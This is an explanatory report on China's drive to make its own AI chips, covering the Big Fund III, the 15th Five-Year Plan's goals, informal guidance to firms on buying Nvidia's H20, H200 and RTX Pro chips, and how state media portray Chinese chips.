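# China's policy and state messaging on making its own AI chips

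## What is China trying to achieve in AI chips, and how is it paying for it?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. This mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip can do thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary computer's main processor can. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. China's government wants Chinese firms to design and make the AI chips that China uses. It treats this as part of self-reliance, the leadership's aim of not depending on foreign suppliers for key technology, including aircraft engines and crop seeds.

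### How a chip gets made, and where China depends on others

Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software, most of which comes from American and European suppliers. A factory called a foundry then builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit, etch and clean the material. Finally, a packaging plant joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without enough of this memory, an AI chip sits idle much of the time.

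Chinese firms are strongest at the first step, design. Huawei, the telecoms company, designs its own AI chips, and so do several smaller firms. Manufacturing is harder. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser and more efficient circuits. The newest generations rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it has never been free to sell them to China. High-bandwidth memory has come almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one.

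China's largest foundry, SMIC, lacks the best chipmaking machines but still made the 7-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023. The phone surprised analysts and the Biden administration, who had thought export controls would prevent such a chip, according to Lim (2024) in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*.

Software is a separate problem. Most AI developers have built their tools on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so even a Chinese chip with good hardware can be inconvenient to use. How far behind China is therefore depends on whether one compares performance per chip, the number of chips made, software or manufacturing tools.

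### US export controls and the chips Nvidia weakened for China

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making them. The chip rule combined a limit on computing performance with a limit on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and sold those versions in China. A year later the US government rewrote the rule around total computing performance, which barred those versions too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, making it better suited to running models than training them. In December 2024 the US restricted high-bandwidth memory as well. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences.

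Four Nvidia products matter in the disputes of 2025 and 2026:

- The H20 is the AI chip that Nvidia weakened to meet US export controls and sold in China.
- The RTX Pro 6000D is a chip for workstations (powerful desktop computers) that Nvidia made for China in 2025 and that can also run AI models.
- The H200 is a much stronger AI chip, one generation behind Nvidia's best when Washington cleared it for conditional sale to China in January 2026.
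- The RTX Pro 5500 is a newer workstation chip that Chinese firms sought to buy in 2026.

The controls on tools hurt China's attempts to make substitute chips. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) describes how the US cut China off from the most sophisticated machines made by ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials. In response, China put more money into less advanced chips and began to build a network of chip companies around Huawei. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim that the controls could backfire by making Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives". Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy worse chips from local suppliers, but the controls gave them one because they could no longer count on being able to buy better chips from abroad.

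### The goals on paper

China's best-known target for chips is 70% self-sufficiency by 2025. DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* gives the usual version, which is 40% of integrated circuits (chips) by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Both percentages come from Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015. In the plan, however, the 70% target is for domestic supply of "core basic components and key basic materials" across manufacturing, a category that includes chips. It was mostly analysts and journalists who turned it into a target for chips alone.

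Either way, chips fell far short of 70%. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China produced 16.7% by value of the chips the country bought in 2021, and it forecast 21.2% for 2026. These figures overstate China's self-sufficiency because foreign companies own many of the factories. Chinese-owned firms accounted for only 6.6% of the 2021 market. The figures also understate it, because the total includes chips that go into phones and computers for export, but no reasonable adjustment would raise the share to 70%. The figures cover all kinds of chips and are no guide to AI chips in particular.

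The current goals are in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature approved on 12 March 2026. Its strongest language on chips is in chapter 8, where the state promises to "adopt unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in a list of technologies. This wording is from *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. Integrated circuits come first on the list, ahead of machine tools, high-end instruments and basic software. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, translates the same Chinese phrase as "extraordinary measures", as does most English coverage.

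The measures that might count as extraordinary are not very exotic. Chapter 8 lists prizes, subsidies that the state pays after a project delivers, open contests for key projects, and special arrangements for assigning talent to major tasks. A later chapter includes a promise that the government will buy more products that Chinese firms have developed independently.

Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* says the plan never spells out the measures, although commentary published alongside it hints at a wider range of tools. The firm found no explicit call in that spring's planning and budget documents for a sweeping replacement of foreign products or a massive new subsidy programme in these sectors. It still expects more subsidies, cheap credit and procurement, because the government's annual work report named semiconductors a "pillar industry".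 It also cautions, rightly it seems, that the state can do only so much to speed up chip development, and that policymakers ultimately have to wait for manufacturers such as SMIC and the memory maker CXMT.

The plan is more specific in its boxes, which list projects by field. On manufacturing, the box on new industries calls for refining mature processes, improving advanced ones, speeding up work on key equipment, materials and components, and developing high-performance processors and high-density memory. The AI entry in the box on frontier science opens with "high-performance AI chips and highly available basic software stacks". Elsewhere the plan asks for an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software for computing, which seems to be a response to dependence on CUDA. These items roughly match the areas where China relies on foreign suppliers: tools, advanced processes,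 memory and software.

The plan sets no numerical target for chips, so nobody will be able to judge the chip programme against one in 2030. It opens with 20 headline indicators for that year, some of them binding, but none is about chips. The closest are growth in research spending of more than 7% a year, a rise in high-value patents from 16 to more than 22 per 10,000 people, and a larger share of GDP for the core digital industries. Chinese planners still use some self-sufficiency percentages. The Congressional Research Service lists a goal of 85% for seeds, but no figure for semiconductors. Planners may have left one out partly because the earlier 70% target embarrassed them, and partly because a published target would help Washington judge whether its export controls are working, but both explanations are guesses.

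### Big Fund III

Much of the money comes through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. Its third phase, Big Fund III, was set up on 24 May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or $47.5 billion at the time. According to Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024), it has 19 investors, all state-owned and led by the Ministry of Finance. The ministry's share is 60 billion yuan, about 17%. China Development Bank Capital, an arm of the state's main policy bank, holds 10.47%, and Shanghai Guosheng Group, owned by the Shanghai government, holds 8.72%. Zhang (2024) reports in *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion* that the other investors include the country's big state-owned commercial banks and investment firms of the Shenzhen and Beijing city governments.

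The fund buys shares in chip companies, which spend the money on factories or research programmes, and it hopes to sell the shares later at a profit. Unlike a grant, this money is meant to earn a return. Caixin's *China’s ‘Big Fund III’ Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) notes that the fund's investors want returns, but many chip manufacturers struggle to make a profit. State banks that invest in the fund also have to consider their depositors. Returns will take longest in the steps of chipmaking where China is furthest behind, especially lithography.

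The 344 billion yuan reported in headlines is the fund's registered capital, the amount its shareholders have committed rather than money already invested in factories. Shareholders can pay in over several years. China Construction Bank, for example, committed 21.5 billion yuan and said it would pay in full within ten years of the fund's registration. If every investor paid in equal instalments over ten years, the fund would receive about 34 billion yuan a year, though the real schedule may well be faster.

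Compared with its predecessors the fund is large. The first phase raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and the second 204.2 billion in 2019. Together they make 342.9 billion, so the third phase alone slightly exceeds everything that came before. (Zhang gives 98.7 billion for the first phase. That is probably its registered capital at the start, before more investors came in.)

The fund looks smaller when compared with what technology companies spend. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, had capital spending of 50.5 billion yuan in a single quarter of 2026, and seven quarters at that rate would exceed the fund's entire registered capital. The two kinds of spending are not substitutes, because Alibaba is buying data centres and the chips inside them, while the fund is supposed to create the capacity to make chips. But the comparison suggests that technology companies' spending could help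 Chinese chipmakers more than the fund does. If these companies spent even a modest part of their budgets on Chinese chips, the chipmakers would gain revenue on the scale of the fund's yearly investments without selling any shares. Rules that make buyers choose Chinese chips are therefore as much a part of industrial policy as the fund is.

Big Fund III is usually compared with the US CHIPS Act of 2022, which Lim describes as roughly equal in size, with $53 billion in incentives. According to Gao, the American programme consists of $39 billion in grants for chipmakers plus $75 billion in loans and guarantees, whereas Big Fund III takes ownership stakes in companies. Much other state money also goes into Chinese chips. In July 2026, for example, the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor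 fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). A total for Chinese state support would have to include dozens of vehicles like this one, as well as tax breaks and cheap loans.

### What the first two phases achieved

The Big Fund's record is mixed, and parts of it are bad. Lim counts SMIC and the memory maker YMTC among its more prominent successes. YMTC was becoming a challenger to the established American and South Korean memory firms until Washington put it on a trade blacklist in December 2022. The fund's second phase also paid for new SMIC factories and backed Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a Chinese maker of chip tools.

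In 2022 China's anti-corruption authorities announced investigations into the head of the Big Fund, Ding Wenwu, the chief executive of the company that managed its investments, and several other executives. Prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery in March 2024, two months before the fund's third phase began. Gao adds that China's top leaders were frustrated by a years-long failure to develop chips that could replace American ones.

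The most dramatic collapse of the period was Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry that set out in 2018 to rival the Taiwanese market leader TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers. It closed in June 2021 without selling a chip, after malpractice and fraud had left it with a huge shortfall. People often cite it as evidence against the Big Fund, which is a little unfair because its backer was the Wuhan city government. It does show what can happen when local officials with money but no expertise compete for chip plants.

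Big Fund III looks like a partial response to these problems. According to Caixin's commentary, it has fewer local-government investors than the earlier phases and more central planning. Its legal representative, Zhang Xin, formerly worked at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees the chip industry. The fund's remit is also wider. *China's Third Big Fund to Have Wider Investment Scope, Insiders Say* (Li and Fan, 2024) cites an analyst who expected the fund to manage venture capital as well as buy shares, and an unnamed industry source who expected it to keep backing equipment and materials while giving priority to high-bandwidth memory. Central control should reduce the number of failed projects like Wuhan Hongxin. It is less obvious why it would reduce bribery, since the executives under investigation in 2022 worked for the national fund.

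### Where the money has gone so far

Deals usually become public one at a time, when someone notices a change in a company's registration. Two deals from 2026 give an idea of the range.

券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026) reports that a subsidiary fund of Big Fund III became a shareholder of Shenyang Zhengxin, a holding company, at the end of July. Through a chain of other companies, Shenyang Zhengxin controls Compart, a Singapore-headquartered firm that makes parts for the systems that carry gases into chipmaking machines. Compart has more than 70% of the world market for one such part and sells to the leading toolmakers worldwide. The Chinese company behind the takeover, which makes precision components for chip tools, said that foreign firms had long monopolised the core technology. In this case China pursued self-reliance through a purchase, with Chinese investors acquiring a foreign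 supplier in 2025 and the state fund joining them a year later. Compart's products are far removed from AI chips, but a country needs many such obscure parts before it can make AI chips with its own tools.

The second deal is much bigger. In October 2026 another Big Fund III vehicle took 15% of a company set up by Hua Hong, China's second foundry group after SMIC, for the third phase of its plant in Wuxi. 第一财经's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) reports that the company's registered capital rose from $6.68 million to $4.17 billion, which makes the fund's share worth about $625 million. A state policy-finance company took another 14%. Hua Hong has traditionally made older-generation chips for cars, appliances and power supplies, and nothing in the registration ties the plant to AI.

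SMIC has also become more closely tied to the state. The Big Fund became its third-largest shareholder in June 2026 through a record buyout on Shanghai's technology board, according to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026). The fund had already invested in SMIC during earlier phases, so its stake is a poor measure of spending in the third phase.

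Beijing has a separate 60 billion yuan fund for AI itself. Business records from January 2025 list Big Fund III as a partner in this fund, so some of the chip money may go to companies that make models. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads MIIT's science and technology department, said that the AI fund had invested in a batch of good projects, as reported in 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) pointed out that Wei did not name the projects or say how much the fund had invested in them.

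The AI fund's investment in DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, became public anyway. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details of the company's latest fundraising, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised them in Chinese. The fund put 1 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two rounds. Its share of the second round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan, was under 1%, but other state investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, brought the state's share to about 27%, up from 2% in the first. SMIC and CXMT, which Beijing is counting on to make Chinese chips, also invested, so they now own part of a company that needs a great many of those chips. DeepSeek doubled its target during the second round, in part because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips was rising.

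## What have regulators told Chinese firms about buying Nvidia's chips?

Chinese regulators have published very little about which Nvidia chips Chinese firms may buy. They issued a statement when they summoned Nvidia in July 2025. Nearly everything since then has been informal guidance, which officials give firms in meetings or letters without publishing a rule. It became public only because anonymous sources described it to reporters.

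### The H20 in July and August 2025

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data-security regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had said it would let Nvidia sell the chip in China again. The official account, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), reports that the CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents in order to protect Chinese users' network and data security.

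The alleged risk was "backdoors", hidden features that would let someone control a chip or take data from it remotely. To support this suspicion, the CAC said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, notes that two members of Congress had introduced a bill in May to require high-end chips to include mechanisms that detect smuggling, though it had not advanced. But the bill is not evidence that the H20 already contained such a feature, and the CAC named no specific flaw. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

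The summons did not legally bar anyone from buying the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article with a translation of the CAC's statement, explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The fine for failing to fix a security defect would have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for Nvidia. The bigger threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which can end with the government barring a product from critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned firms.

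The CAC opened a review of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Even Chinese companies outside the ruling's scope became wary of dealing with Micron. The CAC did not mention a review of Nvidia in July 2025, but Chinese buyers would have remembered the Micron case.

On 12 August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that authorities had privately sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged its use in government and national-security work, by state enterprises and private companies alike. For other uses, they were apparently closer to advice. State media were attacking the chip's security and performance around the same time.

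The advice worked much like a ban. Reuters later said Beijing had effectively blocked H20 sales from around August, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero.

### The RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025

In mid-September the CAC told companies including ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. The Financial Times reported this, citing three unnamed people, and Bloomberg cited its own unnamed sources in *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

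This instruction was much firmer than the August notices. Officials were now telling private companies to cancel orders, whatever they meant to use the chips for. The CAC gave no public reason, and the order was not obviously connected to the backdoor allegations, which were about a different chip. According to the Financial Times, regulators had concluded that Chinese AI chips now matched the models Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. It is a little odd for a data-security regulator, rather than MIIT, to make purchasing decisions on that basis.

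The corrected reports of the order name only the RTX Pro 6000D. Many people remember the order as a ban on everything Nvidia makes, partly because the Financial Times first reported that the CAC had told companies to stop buying "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, and then removed the word "all". Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), a short summary of the Financial Times story, carries a correction for this reason.

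### Customs checks, state data centres and procurement lists

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to inspect chip shipments. According to its unnamed sources, the officers first checked that companies had stopped ordering the chips Nvidia made for China. Later they also looked for smuggled chips that US export controls barred from China, which in effect helped enforce those controls.

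The strictest domestic-chip requirement applies to data centres that receive public money. In November 2025 Reuters reported, from two unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The rule covers a lot of construction, because local governments have subsidised AI data centres heavily, but it does not apply to a data centre that Alibaba builds entirely with its own money.

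In December the Financial Times reported that Beijing had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to a list of approved suppliers for government agencies and state-owned companies. Officials circulated the list but did not publish it. Such a list is gentler than a ban because it steers buyers toward certain suppliers. But a manager at a state-owned company takes little personal risk by choosing from the list, and could have to justify ignoring it.

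These rules will matter more as the state builds more data centres. In June 2026, news reports described a national data-centre plan worth $295 billion, about six times the registered capital of Big Fund III. If public money pays for a large part of the plan, that part would have to use Chinese chips under the November guidance.

Private companies have faced pressure too. Jay Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, cites market sources who said in July that Chinese AI companies were buying more domestic chips under direct pressure from Beijing. Reports that month also described a plan to tie H200 imports to the use of Chinese chips.

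### The H200 in January 2026

The H200 was far more attractive than either chip that regulators had blocked in 2025, with roughly six times the performance of the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell it to China. Under a US rule that took effect on 15 January, officials review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Beijing then had to decide whether to let the chips in, and it changed its position several times within a month.

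In the first week of January, officials told some technology companies to pause H200 purchases while Beijing worked out its import conditions, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources. The pause was meant to stop companies from stockpiling chips before the conditions were set. *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (The Decoder, 2026) summarises the reports from that time.

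Officials were also considering requiring H200 buyers to buy a set proportion of Chinese AI chips. At a one-to-one ratio, for example, a company that imported 100,000 H200s would also have to buy 100,000 chips from Nvidia's Chinese competitors. It is unclear whether Beijing ever imposed such a quota.

A day later Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve imports for commercial use within the quarter, while keeping the chips out of the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises on security grounds. But Reuters, citing unnamed sources, later reported that officials had called technology companies to meetings on 13 January and told them not to buy the H200 unless it was "necessary", and that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the chip was not permitted to enter China. The Standard published the Reuters report as *China's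 customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*.

One of the sources said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. In December, its sources had said that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. Exemptions for universities and research were under discussion.

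Two weeks later Beijing seemed to reverse itself. On 28 January, four unnamed people told Reuters that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other firms were queuing for later approvals. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* carries the same report. Officials had not yet settled the conditions attached to the approvals, which headlines treated as a breakthrough. A fifth source said that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning their approvals into orders.

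### How many H200s arrived

Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. In May, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 and that Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) both covered the hearing. Kessler's testimony is better evidence than most of the reports about approvals because he spoke publicly and by name.

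The US was partly responsible for the delay. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from the think tank MERICS, mentions reports that additional US security reviews had held up exports. But Reuters judged in January that Beijing's hesitation had been the main barrier.

Days before Kessler's testimony, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company would have to request approval and state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000. That would be less than half the number Beijing had reportedly approved in January, so most of the January approvals had probably not led to purchases.

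Under the plan, companies could use the H200s only to train models and would have to run the models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). Training is the harder job for Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Reuters and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) repeated the report. Together, the deliveries total about 20,000 chips, or 5% of the number approved in January and 1% of the number ordered. A few other companies expected similar shipments soon.

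Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies needed Chinese permission for each import as well as an American licence. They could send the chips they didn't import to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, and use them remotely from the mainland. A company could therefore train its models on Nvidia chips while its mainland data centres remained a market for Chinese ones.

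Fewer than 20,000 chips may have reached the mainland. The technology site The Next Web reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep even the first shipments in Hong Kong, but the Financial Times described small batches entering the mainland.

### The RTX Pro 5500 in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Nvidia unveiled the RTX Pro 5500, which has 84 gigabytes of memory. Later that month Qianer Liu, citing two unnamed sources, reported in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba* that Beijing might let some companies buy it. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), the sources said MIIT had asked companies how many of the chips they planned to buy and for what purpose, and had told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not immediately verify the story,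 and MIIT had made no public comment.

Chinese companies placed orders without waiting for a published approval. On 20 October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s at about $11,400 each, or roughly $35 billion in total. Two of its unnamed sources put total orders from China above six million (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). Weimob, a smaller company that sells marketing and online-shop software, planned to buy about 5,000 of the chips and lease out the computing power it did not need, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

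The previous September, the CAC had made companies drop plans to buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000D chips. A year later, companies were ordering the chip's newer counterpart by the million, apparently with encouragement from MIIT.

This time the main obstacle was supply. Nvidia warned that it could not guarantee the orders, and one of Reuters's sources said partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the chips for the whole world in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites an early November Bloomberg report that buyers would get only tens of thousands of chips over the next few months, about 1% of their orders.

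Chinese companies probably need fewer than the six million RTX Pro 5500s they ordered, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a good reason to ask for ten times as much. The orders for two million H200s, which also far exceeded Nvidia's stock, may be inflated for the same reason. But even a tenth of the RTX Pro 5500 orders would be 600,000 chips, many times the number of H200s delivered by August.

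### Why informal guidance suits Beijing

In January 2026, Chinese companies heard that they should pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, then that they should buy them only when necessary, then that some of them could buy 400,000. The government never announced these changes, and it didn't have to, because it can change an instruction given in a meeting without publishing anything. Changing published rules would have required new documents that anyone could compare with the old ones, so the government would have had to contradict itself in public twice in a month.

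Officials also did not define "necessary", so they could later accept more purchases as necessary without withdrawing the instruction. The Decoder wrote that the ambiguity was probably deliberate, because Beijing would have to monitor the progress of Chinese AI models and adjust. One of Reuters's sources said at the time that the near-ban "might change in the future should things evolve".

Guidance also lets officials treat buyers differently. They can be strict with a ministry's contractor and lenient with ByteDance, and they can approve purchases one company at a time. An unpublished import ban is also easier to deny or to drop in exchange for concessions than a published one, which Washington could cite in trade talks or in a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Reuters listed bargaining with Washington and protecting Chinese chipmakers as possible explanations for the January restrictions,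 but its sources did not know which was right.

The uncertainty falls largely on companies, which have to plan data centres without knowing which chips they will be allowed to use. The Information reported in January that some Chinese server makers had placed non-refundable orders for H200s. Nvidia disputed this, saying it did not take payment for undelivered orders. But the uncertainty also has an advantage for Beijing because, as MERICS observes, it benefits Chinese chipmakers. US export controls had already given companies a reason to buy from them, and Beijing's guidance gives them another.

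## What do officials and state media say about Chinese chips?

Chinese officials give purchasing instructions in private, but they and state media often discuss chips in public. They criticize the chips Nvidia makes for China, say that Chinese chips are improving quickly, and sometimes admit that China is behind. Foreign headlines tend to attribute all of these statements to "China", although a speech by Xi Jinping carries far more weight than a newspaper column.

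### Who speaks for the leadership

A statement has about as much authority as the body that issues it, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), a guide based partly on the work of former CIA analyst Alice Miller. Xi's speeches carry the most authority. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, so an editorial in the paper's own name also represents the leadership's views. A signed opinion piece or an interview in the same paper carries less weight, though the decision to put an interview on the front page is almost certainly deliberate.

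Study Times is the journal of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Its articles are a good guide to how officials are supposed to understand a policy, but they don't set the policy.

Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account that the state broadcaster, CCTV, started in 2019 during the trade war with the United States. Qian Wei, a manager at CCTV's parent company, has described such accounts as "light cavalry" in the contest for public opinion. The account is clearly part of state media, but the government can distance itself from its posts more easily than from a ministry's statement.

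Global Times belongs to People's Daily but has to earn its own money, and Miller considered nothing in it authoritative. The propaganda system still sets its general direction, and People's Daily can tell it to cover particular topics. As a result, its articles may or may not signal what the state intends, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*. They are a safer guide to what people in China are allowed to say.

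None of the chip articles discussed below is a People's Daily editorial, so Xi is the only source here who explicitly speaks for the leadership.

### The attack on the H20

In early August 2025, soon after the CAC summoned Nvidia, People's Daily ran an opinion piece titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" It said Nvidia had to produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the trust of Chinese users. Yuyuan Tantian, a less authoritative outlet, went further on 10 August, calling the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe". According to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025), it also claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow Nvidia chips to be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor, and the CAC had not shown that one existed.

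The criticism that the H20 was not advanced is fair, but only because Nvidia had weakened the chip to meet US export controls. It isn't evidence about Nvidia's best chips, or about whether Chinese chips were any better. Reuters' *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a commentary published that week, judged that chips from Huawei and Cambricon were still far behind Nvidia's.

Yuyuan Tantian ended by telling readers that, as consumers, they could choose not to buy the H20. Few ordinary consumers buy H20s, and the Reuters commentary suggested that the intended readers were technology companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, which were applying for the chips at the time. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that officials had been privately sending companies notices with much the same advice. The Reuters commentary also cited Washington's recent arrangement to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue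 from H20 sales in China as a likely irritant, since part of what Chinese buyers paid would go to the US government.

### State television's comparison table

On 16 September 2025, CCTV covered Premier Li Qiang's visit to a data centre in Qinghai province belonging to China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. The report included a chart comparing Chinese AI chips with two of Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20*. The PPU, from Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, drew the most attention. T-Head had supplied about 72% of the data centre's chips, according to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*, and smaller Chinese firms such as MetaX and Biren had supplied the rest.

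Headlines had the PPU matching the H20, among them TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head PPU Lands China Unicom Deal, Reportedly Matches NVIDIA H20 Performance* (2025). The Chinese electronics site EEFocus (2025) published figures from the chart:

| Chip | Memory | Memory type | Speed of links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head PPU | 96 GB | HBM2e | 700 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | HBM3 (newer) | 900 GB/s |
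| Nvidia A800 | 80 GB | HBM2e | 400 GB/s |

On these figures, the PPU has as much memory as the H20 but trails it in the other two columns. None of the columns shows how fast the chips calculate. Both Nvidia chips are models the company weakened for China, and the A800 is a slowed version of a chip from 2020. EEFocus nevertheless concluded that Chinese AI chips had gone from a fallback to the better choice.

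Alibaba made a more modest claim when it formally launched the PPU in January 2026, positioning the chip between the A800 and the H20, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba unveils new AI chip to rival Nvidia's China offerings* (2026).

The premier's visit is probably a better signal of policy than the chart, because one of China's most senior officials was endorsing a working data centre full of Chinese chips around the time the CAC was telling companies to cancel their RTX Pro 6000D orders.

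### "The most powerful AI chip in China"

On 22 September 2026, Alibaba unveiled the Zhenwu V900. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the "most powerful AI chip in China today" and said it had three times the performance of Alibaba's previous chip, the M890 (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*).

Both comparisons are within China. Wu did not say that the V900 matched Nvidia's best chips, which Nvidia cannot sell there. Taken literally, his words would put the V900 ahead of the Nvidia H200s that had reached China that summer. But *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026), in Global Times, reported a narrower claim, that the company called the V900 the most powerful *Chinese* AI chip in computing performance.

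Outsiders can't check either version, because Alibaba did not publish even a theoretical figure for the chip's computing speed (Downing, 2026, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*). The word "today" is also premature, since mass production and sales were not due to begin until the first quarter of 2027.

Alibaba's sales figures are more concrete. In May 2026 the company said it had shipped a total of more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips to over 400 customers, according to *Alibaba unveils new AI chip* (Cheng, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. Zhang reports that it had more than 650 corporate customers by September. These figures suggest that Chinese companies are willing to use the chips, but they don't show how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

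### The claim that US controls help Chinese chipmakers

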